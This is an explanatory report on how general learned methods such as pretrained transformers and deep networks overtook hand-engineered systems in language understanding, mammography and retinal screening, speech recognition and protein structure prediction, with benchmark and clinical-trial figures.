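Whether a general model beats a specialist can depend on how it is prompted. *DetPO* (2026) reports results on 20 detection datasets that include aerial photographs, X-rays and wildlife, with only a few labelled examples for each. With ordinary prompts, every general model tested except Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the specialised detectors. After a program used the examples to improve the prompts, general models did better than the detectors. The detectors had not been trained on these datasets, so the result doesn't show that general models would beat a detector fully trained on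 them.

Adding vision tasks to a general model can also weaken its other abilities. In *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation* (2026), the model SenseNova-Vision performs strongly against Youtu-VL and is competitive with Vision Banana. But it scores 79.0 on a test of general visual understanding, while Bagel, a general multimodal model without this additional training, scores 83.3. A company with plenty of labelled pictures that needs only one task may therefore still do better with a specialised network.

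## Language understanding: pretrained transformers, 2018 to 2019

By 2017 the best programs for understanding text were already neural networks that learned from examples, but researchers designed a separate network for each task. Language is therefore a test of whether a general method can overtake its rivals in the same way when they are learned systems too.

The expert knowledge in these programs was mostly in how the network was wired. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes a leading system for textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. LSTMs read both sentences in both directions, and further layers compared the words of one sentence with those of the other. A second set of LSTMs processed the comparisons, and a final stage pooled their outputs to produce an answer. A system for working out which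 phrases refer to the same person had a quite different design. It scored possible phrases and then ranked the links between them.

These systems usually shared the same kind of input, pretrained word vectors. These gave each word a list of numbers, learned from a large collection of text so that words used in similar ways got similar lists. But each word had only one list, so "bank" looked the same beside "river" as beside "loan". The rest of the network had to learn its task from labelled examples. In the 2019 talk *Task-Independent Sentence Understanding Models*, Bowman describes the standard approach as paying people to label 10,000 to a million examples, at 5 to 50 cents each.

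### Self-attention, pretraining and fine-tuning

A transformer also represents each token by a list of numbers, but it revises the list at every layer according to the surrounding text. It does this by self-attention. The layer scores how relevant each visible token is to the one it is revising, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens)

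If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then takes a weighted average of the information from those tokens.

In June 2018, OpenAI released GPT, a transformer trained in two stages. OpenAI first pretrained it to predict the next token in a collection of books, a task that needs no human labels, and then fine-tuned the whole network on labelled examples for one specific task. Google followed in October with BERT, which was pretrained differently (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

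In the sentence "my dog is hairy", GPT has to predict "dog" from "my" alone, because an input that included the words to the right of "my" would contain the answer. BERT instead selects 15% of the tokens at random and predicts them from the words on both sides. If it selects "hairy", it replaces the word with a blank 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. BERT doesn't always use a blank because blanks never occur in fine-tuning.

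The network then assigns a probability to each of about 30,000 possible tokens. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If "hairy" gets 2%, the loss is 3.9, and if it gets 5%, the loss is 3.0. Training adjusts the parameters to make the word more likely in that position. BERT also learned to predict whether two passages were adjacent in the original text.

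The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters, and fine-tuning it for a task with three possible answers adds an output layer with only 3,072 weights. Starting from the pretrained network, Devlin's team could reproduce any of their results in at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU.

### The GLUE record

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. The overall score is the average of the task scores, out of 100.

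| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | LSTM with ordinary word vectors, one network per task | 63.9 |
| April 2018 | The same with attention and ELMo | 66.5 |
| April 2018 | The same, trained on all tasks together | 70.0 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT (large) | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | A BERT variant fine-tuned on several tasks together | 83.9 |
| July 2019 | XLNet, with a different pretraining objective | 88.4 |
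| July 2019 | RoBERTa, a retrained BERT | 88.5 |

Peters and colleagues introduced ELMo, which replaces fixed word vectors with ones that depend on the whole sentence. These vectors come from a pretrained pair of LSTM language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards.

The record rose by 18 points in about fifteen months, but the benchmark was too new to have a trend. The score had risen from 70.0 to 72.8 in two months, and at that rate BERT's further 7.7 points would have taken five and a half months. They took four, so by this estimate BERT was only six weeks early. The estimate is even less reliable than the one for AlexNet, because the GLUE organisers had not tuned the first baselines to compete with the best specialised systems.

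Devlin and colleagues make a better comparison by collecting the best pre-GPT result on each of eight GLUE tasks. Those results averaged 74.0. GPT averaged 75.1 but trailed the earlier systems on four of the eight tasks. BERT averaged 82.1 and beat them on all eight. So GPT, the first pretrained transformer, was only about level with the best earlier systems, and BERT took a clear lead four months later.

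On older tests, BERT's gains were mostly smaller. In SQuAD 1.1, a program answers a question by marking the relevant words in a passage. A group of networks using ELMo scored 87.4 in November 2017, and within about a year specialised systems reached 91.7, above the estimated human score of 91.2. BERT reached 93.2, a gain of 1.5 points, or about four months of progress at the earlier pace. In recognising names of people, places and organisations, BERT scored 92.8, slightly below the best earlier system's 93.1.

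BERT gained most on tasks that were new or had few labelled examples. On SWAG, a 2018 test of choosing the most likely continuation of a sentence, it scored 86.3%, compared with 59.2% for the ELMo baseline published with the test. But GPT had already reached 78.0%, and SWAG was too new to have an earlier trend against which to measure a jump.

Language was therefore lagging in a weaker sense than object recognition had been. One pretrained network overtook specialized systems on many tasks almost at once, much as a single ImageNet network had done in vision, but on tasks with an earlier record, the gain was often of ordinary size. The method also came only partly from outside the field. Google had designed the transformer for translation, a language task. Fine-tuning a pretrained network was standard in vision, but Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had already tried it on text in 2015, three years before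 GPT.

### Comparison with people

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated a human score of 87.1 on the GLUE benchmark. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five people on up to 500 test items. XLNet and RoBERTa passed this score in July 2019, weeks after the estimate appeared.

The estimate of human performance is conservative. People did worst relative to BERT at recognising duplicate questions, where Nangia and Bowman struggled to write instructions that matched the official labels. BERT had learned the labelling conventions from 364,000 examples. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, although this selection also removes items that people find hard.

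More than half of the final 4.5-point rise, between May and July 2019, came from one task with 146 test items, each asking what a pronoun refers to. Until mid-2019, no system on the leaderboard beat the 65.1% scored by always giving the more common answer. XLNet then scored 90.4%, which added 2.8 points to its overall score because each task is a ninth of the average. Without that gain, XLNet would have been below the human estimate. If we exclude the task from both averages, however, XLNet leads by about 88 to 86.

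Solving the pronoun task also required some task-specific engineering. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) describe using a separate language tool to pick out noun phrases that the pronoun might refer to, then training the network to rank the right one highest. For another task, they let the program compare candidate answers with each other, which they say makes the problem much easier. The general method accounted for most of the performance, but studying individual tasks still helped researchers reach the top of the leaderboard.

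Nangia and Bowman also measured how far pretraining can replace labelled examples. BERT scored 75.8 with at most 5,000 examples per task, 70.7 with 1,000 and 68.5 with 500. Even with 500, it beat the best ELMo baseline that used a separate network for each task, although that baseline could train on all the labelled examples, up to 393,000 for a single task.

Because models had little room left to improve on GLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled eight harder tasks in *SuperGLUE*. Their best BERT system scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8, a gap of 18.3 points. The gap was partly by design, since the organisers had removed proposed tasks that were too easy for BERT. It still closed in less than two years. VentureBeat reported in January 2021 that Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena had both passed the human score. Bowman, who helped to create both benchmarks, said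 then that SuperGLUE could detect little further progress.

### What produced the gains

ELMo improved results through pretraining without a transformer. When Peters and colleagues added it to existing systems for six tasks, scores rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Some of those systems were slightly behind the state of the art, so the gains over the previous best scores were smaller, from 0.1 to 3.2 points.

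The step from ELMo to GPT is harder to interpret. Bowman lists several changes made at once: GPT used a transformer, fine-tuned the entire network for each task and trained on long passages instead of isolated sentences. The GLUE scores don't separate the transformer's contribution from that of the other changes. The LSTM comparisons described earlier suggest that the transformer helped more at larger scale, but they measured text prediction, not performance on these tasks.

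For the steps after GPT there are better experiments. Devlin's team trained versions of BERT with one feature changed at a time, and Liu's team later retrained the large version without changing its basic design or the masked-word objective. On MultiNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, the two sets of results form a chain:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
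| Predict hidden words instead of the next word | 82.1 | 83.9 | 1.8 |
| Add the task of judging adjacent passages | 83.9 | 84.4 | 0.5 |
| Enlarge the network from 110 to 340 million parameters | 84.4 | 86.6 | 2.2 |
| Improve the training recipe | 86.6 | 89.0 | 2.4 |
| Use ten times as much text | 89.0 | 89.3 | 0.3 |
| Train five times as long | 89.3 | 90.2 | 0.9 |

The starting point is a network trained like GPT but on BERT's larger collection of text. It scored 82.1%, the same as GPT scored on the official test. The two scores come from different sets of questions, but they suggest that the extra text did little at this size.

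No single change dominates the chain, and a different order could give different shares. The objective mattered much more on SQuAD. A network that sees only the words to the left scored 77.8 there, compared with 87.9 for the masked-word version, because seeing only those words is a serious handicap when marking an answer in the middle of a passage. Adding an LSTM that reads in both directions raised the first network's score to 84.9, still three points below the masked-word version.

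The 2.4 points for the recipe reflect both better settings and much more training. BERT trained on 256 million sequences of text, while RoBERTa's first run used about 800 million, and most of these were longer than BERT's. The small gain from extra text also understates the text's value, because Liu's team first added it without training for longer. The network could make more use of it in the later, longer runs.

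Devlin and colleagues found that removing the adjacent-passages task reduced accuracy, while Liu and colleagues found that removing it did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. Liu's team suggests that Devlin's team may have dropped the task but kept feeding the network pairs of separate passages, leaving it less continuous text to learn from.

Liu and colleagues conclude that BERT was "significantly undertrained". After better and longer training with its original masked-word objective, BERT matched XLNet, whose results had seemed to show the value of a new objective.

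### Shortcuts

A high benchmark score can also come from patterns that happen to predict the right label. To check for this, GLUE includes a diagnostic set of expert-written sentence pairs that differ in small but important ways. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second does not imply the first. The best of the original baselines scored 0.28 and people scored 0.80, on a scale where guessing scores about zero.

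The SuperGLUE paper reports that the best diagnostic score was 0.42 by July 2019. Systems had overtaken people on the main benchmark but had closed only about a quarter of the gap with them on the diagnostic set. They scored at or below chance on some kinds of sentence, including those with "or". The set deliberately concentrates on difficult cases, so its scores don't show how often these errors would occur in ordinary text.

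Two other papers from 2019 looked for specific shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether inference systems label one sentence as following from another just because the two use the same words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT had been trained for inference on MultiNLI, where word overlap usually predicts the right answer. On examples where overlap pointed to the wrong answer, BERT scored far below chance.

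Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a task in which a program chooses the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. BERT scored 77%, three points below the score of untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct options. Niven and Kao added a second version of each problem, with the claim negated and the correct and incorrect options swapped, so that these words no longer predicted the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, when guessing would score 50%.

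This second result is more damaging because it removes almost all of BERT's apparent ability on that task. But it doesn't show that the gains on GLUE were equally hollow. The older networks that McCoy's team tested also relied on word overlap and did no better overall than BERT, so the shortcut can't easily explain BERT's lead over them. McCoy and colleagues also found that BERT could handle the difficult sentences once its training data included similar ones. The original data had few examples that required it to learn the difference. Without such extra examples, RoBERTa later got roughly three-quarters of McCoy's sentences right, which suggests that better pretraining reduces reliance on the shortcut but doesn't eliminate it.

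There is little direct evidence on how far the leading models of 2026 still use these shortcuts, since developers don't usually report scores on either test. Most of these models answer from written instructions and no longer need fine-tuning on each benchmark, so they have less chance to pick up the quirks of one dataset. But both tests have been public since 2019, so a model may have seen the answers in pretraining. New sentences built on the same principles would be a fairer test.

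## Medical images: from computer-aided detection to deep learning

By 2008, radiologists in the United States were using computer-aided detection (CAD) software to help them read most screening mammograms, the breast X-rays that women without symptoms have every year or two. CAD software was hand-engineered, much like the vision programs before AlexNet. Deep networks began to outperform it around 2016. Because registries record which women later develop cancer, researchers can check how well such programs work in real clinics as well as on test images.

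### How the older programs worked

A CAD program first searched a mammogram for candidates, places that might contain a tumour. AuntMinnieEurope's *New neural network outperforms CAD for mammography* (2016) describes one such system, built by Dutch researchers. Its detector computed five numbers at each place. Two were high at the centre of a lump, two responded to the lines that often radiate from a malignant one, and the fifth gave the size at which the response was strongest. The program then outlined each candidate and computed 74 hand-designed features describing its contrast, texture, shape and surroundings. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, turned these features into a score. Commercial programs marked the highest-scoring places on the image, and the radiologist decided whether any needed a closer look.

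Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Only about 5 in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. For every 1,000 women screened, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity therefore flags four with cancer and about 100 without it. CAD programs had to mark even faint signs to be useful to an expert, so most of their marks were false alarms.

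*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reports an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without a CAD program. The cases included 31 cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. The program marked at least one place in the images of 82% of the women without cancer. With its help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of healthy women they wanted to recall for more tests also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. If the same changes occurred in ordinary screening, where perhaps 2 women in 1,000 have a cancer that radiologists miss, the program would help find one extra cancer per 5,000 women screened and add about 350 recalls.

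### CAD in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998, mainly on evidence from tests on selected images. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to pay more for its use. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. CAD cost over $400 million a year.

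*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a 2023 review, describes a 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues that found lower overall accuracy with computer-aided detection (CAD). The study covered 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Doctors performed 20% more biopsies but found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

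Lehman's team had far more data, with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was nearly identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Perhaps they relied on the program too much and overlooked areas it had not marked, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. The results were the same when the team excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

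CAD did better in a British trial, where it replaced the second of two radiologists. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared this with one radiologist using CAD in a trial of 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both ways. In that group, two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers and one radiologist with CAD found 198, although the recall rate was higher with CAD (3.9% versus 3.4%). So CAD may have been good enough to replace a second reader, even though it gave American radiologists, who mostly worked alone, no measurable help.

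### Old and new programs on the same images

In *Large scale deep learning for computer aided detection of mammographic lesions* (2017), Kooi, Litjens and colleagues compared the 74-feature program with a convolutional network. They trained both on about 45,000 images and gave both the same candidates, so only the scoring differed. The test set had 18,180 images from 2,064 women, with 271 malignant lesions. The network did better at strict thresholds, where a program reports only the most suspicious places and misses more cancers. At lenient thresholds, which are closer to how clinics used CAD, the two programs performed about equally. Adding hand-designed features improved the network further, especially features describing location and surroundings, because its input was only a small patch around each candidate.

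The new method started modestly, but later networks had a clearer lead. According to Ridley's *Deep learning elevates mammography CAD performance*, Dutch researchers reported in 2018 that deep-learning CAD did better than traditional CAD. In 2019, Ray Mayo and colleagues ran a network and an older commercial program on the same 250 mammograms. The network made 69% fewer false marks with no loss of sensitivity.

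The best comparison over time comes from photographs of the retina, which doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested two versions of their program on a public collection called Messidor-2. The first relied on hand-designed features, while the second used convolutional networks to detect the individual signs of disease. Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google then tested a network that graded the whole photograph.

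| Program | Year | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per 100 healthy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff's, with hand-designed features | 2013 | 96.8% | 59.4% | 41 |
| Abràmoff's, with convolutional networks | 2016 | 96.8% | 87.0% | 13 |
| Google's network | 2016 | 96.1% | 93.9% | 6 |

The first two rows are directly comparable because Abràmoff's team judged both versions against the same specialists' diagnoses. False alarms fell by two thirds at the same sensitivity. Google's team used its own panel of doctors and graded single photographs instead of patients, so its further improvement is less certain.

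Convolutional networks led two medical imaging contests in 2016. In CAMELYON16, programs looked for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Every team had the same 270 training slides, and the organisers tested the entries on another 129. Convolutional networks took the first 19 places among 32 entries. In LUNA16, programs looked for small growths in 888 lung scans. The leading entries used convolutional networks, but they started from candidates that older detectors had found and the organisers had supplied. Combined, these entries found over 95% of the growths with fewer than one false alarm per scan.

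### Comparisons with doctors

The best-known papers of these years compared networks with doctors instead of with older programs. They mostly used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure performance. This is the probability that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the disease than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1.

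Gulshan's team trained its network on 128,175 retinal photographs, each graded by three to seven doctors. On 9,963 new photographs, the network had an AUC of 0.991 and was about as accurate as the eight ophthalmologists who graded them. In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford trained a network on 129,450 pictures of skin disease. On pictures with a biopsy result, it performed roughly as well as the dermatologists, at least 21 of whom took part in the comparison. Its AUC was 0.96 for telling common skin cancers from harmless growths and 0.94 for telling melanomas from moles. But the dermatologists couldn't examine the patient or ask how long the spot had been there.

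Kooi, Gubern-Merida and colleagues used small regions of mammograms in *A comparison between a deep convolutional neural network and radiologists*. Half of the regions contained a malignant lesion, and the rest were false alarms from a traditional CAD program. In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google published a study of whole screening examinations.

| Test | Network's AUC | Doctors' average AUC |
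|---|---|---|
| 398 regions of mammograms (2016) | 0.87 | 0.84 (four radiologists) |
| 129 lymph-node slides, CAMELYON16 | 0.994 | 0.810 (eleven pathologists with about a minute per slide) |
| About 500 breast examinations (2020) | 0.740 | 0.625 (six radiologists) |

The time limit probably explains much of the difference on the slides. A pathologist with no time limit took about 30 hours and reached 0.966. The lead in the first row is small enough to be due to chance.

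McKinney's team also compared the network with the decisions radiologists had made in practice for 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. The network's rate of false alarms was 1.2 percentage points lower in Britain and 5.7 lower in the United States, and its rate of missed cancers was 2.7 and 9.4 points lower. The team did not run a traditional CAD program on these examinations, so the results do not show whether the network was far ahead of older software or only slightly ahead.

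### Did pretraining on photographs matter?

Gulshan's and Esteva's teams both started from a network already trained to classify ImageNet's everyday photographs, as R-CNN had done for object detection. At first sight, the medical systems seem to have reused what vision networks had learned about everyday objects.

Maithra Raghu and colleagues tested the value of ImageNet pretraining in 2019 by training the same networks with and without it. With about 250,000 retinal photographs, a standard network reached an AUC of 0.967 with pretraining and 0.964 without. With only 5,000 photographs, it reached 0.946 with pretraining and 0.922 without. A much smaller network trained on the same 5,000 photographs reached 0.936 without pretraining, so part of the apparent benefit came from using a network that was too large for the data. Pretraining also made training faster.

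Medical imaging therefore gained more from the training procedure, and from hardware and software that could handle large networks, than from the features those networks had learned from photographs. Researchers had already tried training small convolutional networks on mammograms in the mid-1990s, but they had few images and slow computers. Medical imaging probably became a lagging domain only after 2012. The first strong results were delayed partly because images took time to collect and label, and Gulshan's team needed 54 doctors to grade its photographs.

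### New hospitals and ordinary clinics

A network can score much lower on images from a different source. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* (Ribli, Horváth and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that had an AUC of 0.95 on INbreast, a small public collection. Its AUC was 0.85 in the DREAM Challenge, a contest that used mammograms from routine American screening. It placed second, and no entry matched the radiologists. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9%, the best program had a specificity of 66.2%, compared with their 90.5%.

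Sometimes a network learns to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those institutions and 0.815 on images from a third. A network could identify which institution an X-ray came from almost perfectly. This was a good clue to the diagnosis, because about 34% of the X-rays from one of the first two institutions showed pneumonia, compared with only 1% from the other.

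Retinal programs had similar problems. In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven of them on photographs of 23,724 American veterans and found sensitivities between 51% and 86%. In Thai clinics, Google's program rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that weren't dark enough. McKinney's results were more encouraging, because a version of that network trained only on British mammograms still produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives on American mammograms than American radiologists had.

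### Screening trials

The strongest evidence from clinics comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a deep learning program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas.

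An early safety analysis covered 80,033 women. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the figures for the whole trial were 6.4 and 5.0, and that radiologists had 44% less reading work with the program.

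Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, since some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published this result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the underlying counts.

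| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the program, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's preset condition for accepting the program was ruling out an increase of 20% or more, and the result only just meets it. The trial shows that one radiologist can safely read most mammograms with the program's help. It doesn't establish that the program prevents interval cancers, although some news reports presented the 12% as a proven reduction.

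Only about a third of the 6.7-point rise in sensitivity comes from fewer interval cancers. Radiologists using the program found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. If the number found at screening had stayed at 262 and interval cancers had fallen to 82, sensitivity would have been 76.2%. The rest of the rise comes from cancers that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screening, or perhaps never. The European position paper describes finding the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection would produce that pattern, but overdiagnosis of slow-growing invasive tumours might too. If the program mainly brings diagnoses forward, women screened with it should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

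Part of the gap between performance on test sets and in clinics arises because radiologists can't act on every high score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 Norwegian study, tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI on old mammograms. The software gave its highest score, 10, to 45.0% of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer. But Transpara's makers set the scale so that about one examination in ten gets a 10. Recalling all those women would mean about 100 recalls per 1,000 women screened, compared with roughly 20 in MASAI. Radiologists therefore have to dismiss most of the highest scores, including some for women who have cancer.

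The Norwegian study also tested a newer version, which gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. The newer version's AUC was 0.928, and three other programs scored between 0.921 and 0.928 on Norwegian data. These figures may mean that networks are also reaching a plateau. The images could be the limit, since no program can find a tumour that is not yet visible.

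Larger studies outside Sweden also found more cancers with AI support. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in 2025, covered 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Because the radiologists chose when to use the program, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI program read the images independently and the radiologists did not see its results. Adding the program to two radiologists gave better results than the two alone.

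MASAI used one program and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced, as The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes. Its researchers had not finished analysing costs. England is now running a much larger trial, a £10 million programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The National Health Service had begun recruiting for the trial, named EDITH, by December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

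No large trial has compared the new programs with traditional CAD, but the British trial of 2008 and MASAI both compared software-assisted reading with standard double reading. In the British trial, one radiologist with traditional CAD found almost exactly as many cancers as two radiologists. In MASAI, radiologists using Transpara found 29% more cancers than double reading did, although two radiologists still read the highest-scoring examinations. The trials took place in different countries, and the British one used film instead of digital images, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much the software improved.

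### The size of the jump and the delay

None of these records allows a reliable estimate of how many years ahead of trend a new program was. AI Impacts' method needs at least two earlier results on the same measure, and there is only one for the Messidor-2 photographs. Replacing the hand-designed features in Abràmoff's program cut the false-alarm rate by 27.6 percentage points in three years. That was exactly on trend if older programs had been improving by 9.2 points a year, and ten or more years ahead only if they had been improving by 2.1 points a year or less. Either is possible, because nobody ran a series of older programs on these photographs.

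In the first comparison on the same mammograms, the network had a clear advantage only at strict thresholds, so its arrival looks more like the start of faster progress than a large step. The effect in clinics can't be converted into years, because traditional CAD had not measurably increased the number of cancers that American radiologists found, and the formula would divide by a rate of about zero.

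Practice followed slowly. Kooi's comparison appeared online in August 2016, almost four years after AlexNet. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its main result almost five years later. Retinal screening moved faster. In April 2018 the FDA authorised a version of Abràmoff's program that could make a referral decision without a doctor. In the trial behind that decision, with 900 people at ten primary-care sites, the program had a specificity of 90.7% and a sensitivity of 87.2%, compared with a sensitivity of 96.8% on Messidor-2. That trial could compare the program with an expert diagnosis straight away, whereas MASAI had to follow women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

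## Hybrid systems: learned parts inside engineered programs

R-CNN and the 2016 version of Abràmoff's retinal program were hybrid systems, engineered programs in which developers had replaced one or more parts with learned ones. In many fields, researchers first replaced the weakest component, often one that scored or estimated something from messy data, with a trained network and left the rest of the program, its frame, unchanged. AlphaGo, for example, used neural networks within a tree search. Later, researchers either trained a network to do the frame's work too or kept the frame because it still did that work better or more efficiently.

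A hybrid can often set a record earlier than a fully learned system, because its learned part only has to beat the part it replaces, while a fully learned system has to do everything the old program does. One large jump can therefore become two smaller ones. For example, if a fully learned system would put the record ten years ahead of its old trend, but a hybrid has already put it six years ahead, the fully learned system adds only four years.

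### Speech recognition

For decades, most speech recognisers used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a path through a series of unseen states. Each state stands for part of a speech sound, such as the start of an "a". The program takes a short slice of the recording every hundredth of a second and looks for the sentence with the highest score:

score = fit of the slices to the states + fit of the states to the words + likelihood of the words

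All three terms are logarithms of probabilities. The first, the acoustic score, came from sums of bell curves that researchers fitted to recordings. The second depends on a pronunciation dictionary and the third on a language model.

A neural network can take over computing the acoustic score without any change to the rest of the program. It looks at several slices of audio at once and estimates the probability of each state given the sound. The hidden Markov model uses the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so the program divides the network's estimate by how common the state is. If the network gives 30% to a state that makes up 10% of all speech, and 20% to a state that makes up 2%, the ratios are 3 and 10, so the sound fits the rarer state better.

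Speech researchers had built such hybrids with small networks since around 1990, so the idea was home-grown. In 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton used a deep network on TIMIT, a test of recognising individual speech sounds. Its error rate was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier system they listed. In a joint article in 2012, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM compared old and new acoustic models trained on the same recordings:

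| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with the old acoustic model | Error with a deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Voice searches (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

On telephone speech, Microsoft's 2011 network also did slightly better than an old model trained on 2,000 hours, which had an error rate of 17.1%. But it may not have set a record, because IBM reports 15.2% for its system that won a government evaluation of telephone speech in 2004, although perhaps on different recordings. IBM's system combined several recognisers, while Microsoft's program was simpler. The network was much better than the part it replaced, but the record fell mainly in the following years. IBM reached 8.0% on Switchboard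 in 2015 and Microsoft 5.1% in 2017, close to the error rate of professional transcribers.

End-to-end networks, which turn sound directly into letters or pieces of words, took longer to catch up with hybrids. In 2015, Google's Listen, Attend and Spell had an error rate of 10.3% on voice searches, compared with 8.0% for a hybrid. By the end of 2017, an improved version trained on 12,500 hours of speech had reached 5.6%, compared with 6.7% for Google's best hybrid. Replacing the hybrid's engineered parts therefore brought a modest gain, eight years after the first deep acoustic models. End-to-end networks have since become the usual design, and leading recognisers still use them in 2026.

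### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that experimenters have determined but not yet published. The usual score, GDT, averages the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. If those shares are 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%, the score is 55.

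Older programs often assembled a protein's shape from fragments of known proteins and searched for a low-energy arrangement. They improved when they could predict which amino acids end up close together. These predictions rely on related proteins in other species, because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. By 2016, a team led by Jinbo Xu was using a deep network to make these predictions. The precision of the contest's best contact predictions rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, so the field was already improving quickly when DeepMind entered.

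DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, was still a hybrid. A network predicted how likely each possible distance was for every pair of amino acids. A separate program then bent the chain to make this penalty as small as possible:

penalty = − sum over pairs of ln P(distance) + penalty for unlikely angles + penalty for overlapping atoms

As with BERT's loss, the first term was larger when the network had given a distance a low probability. AlphaFold produced good structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, and the next best team did so for 14.

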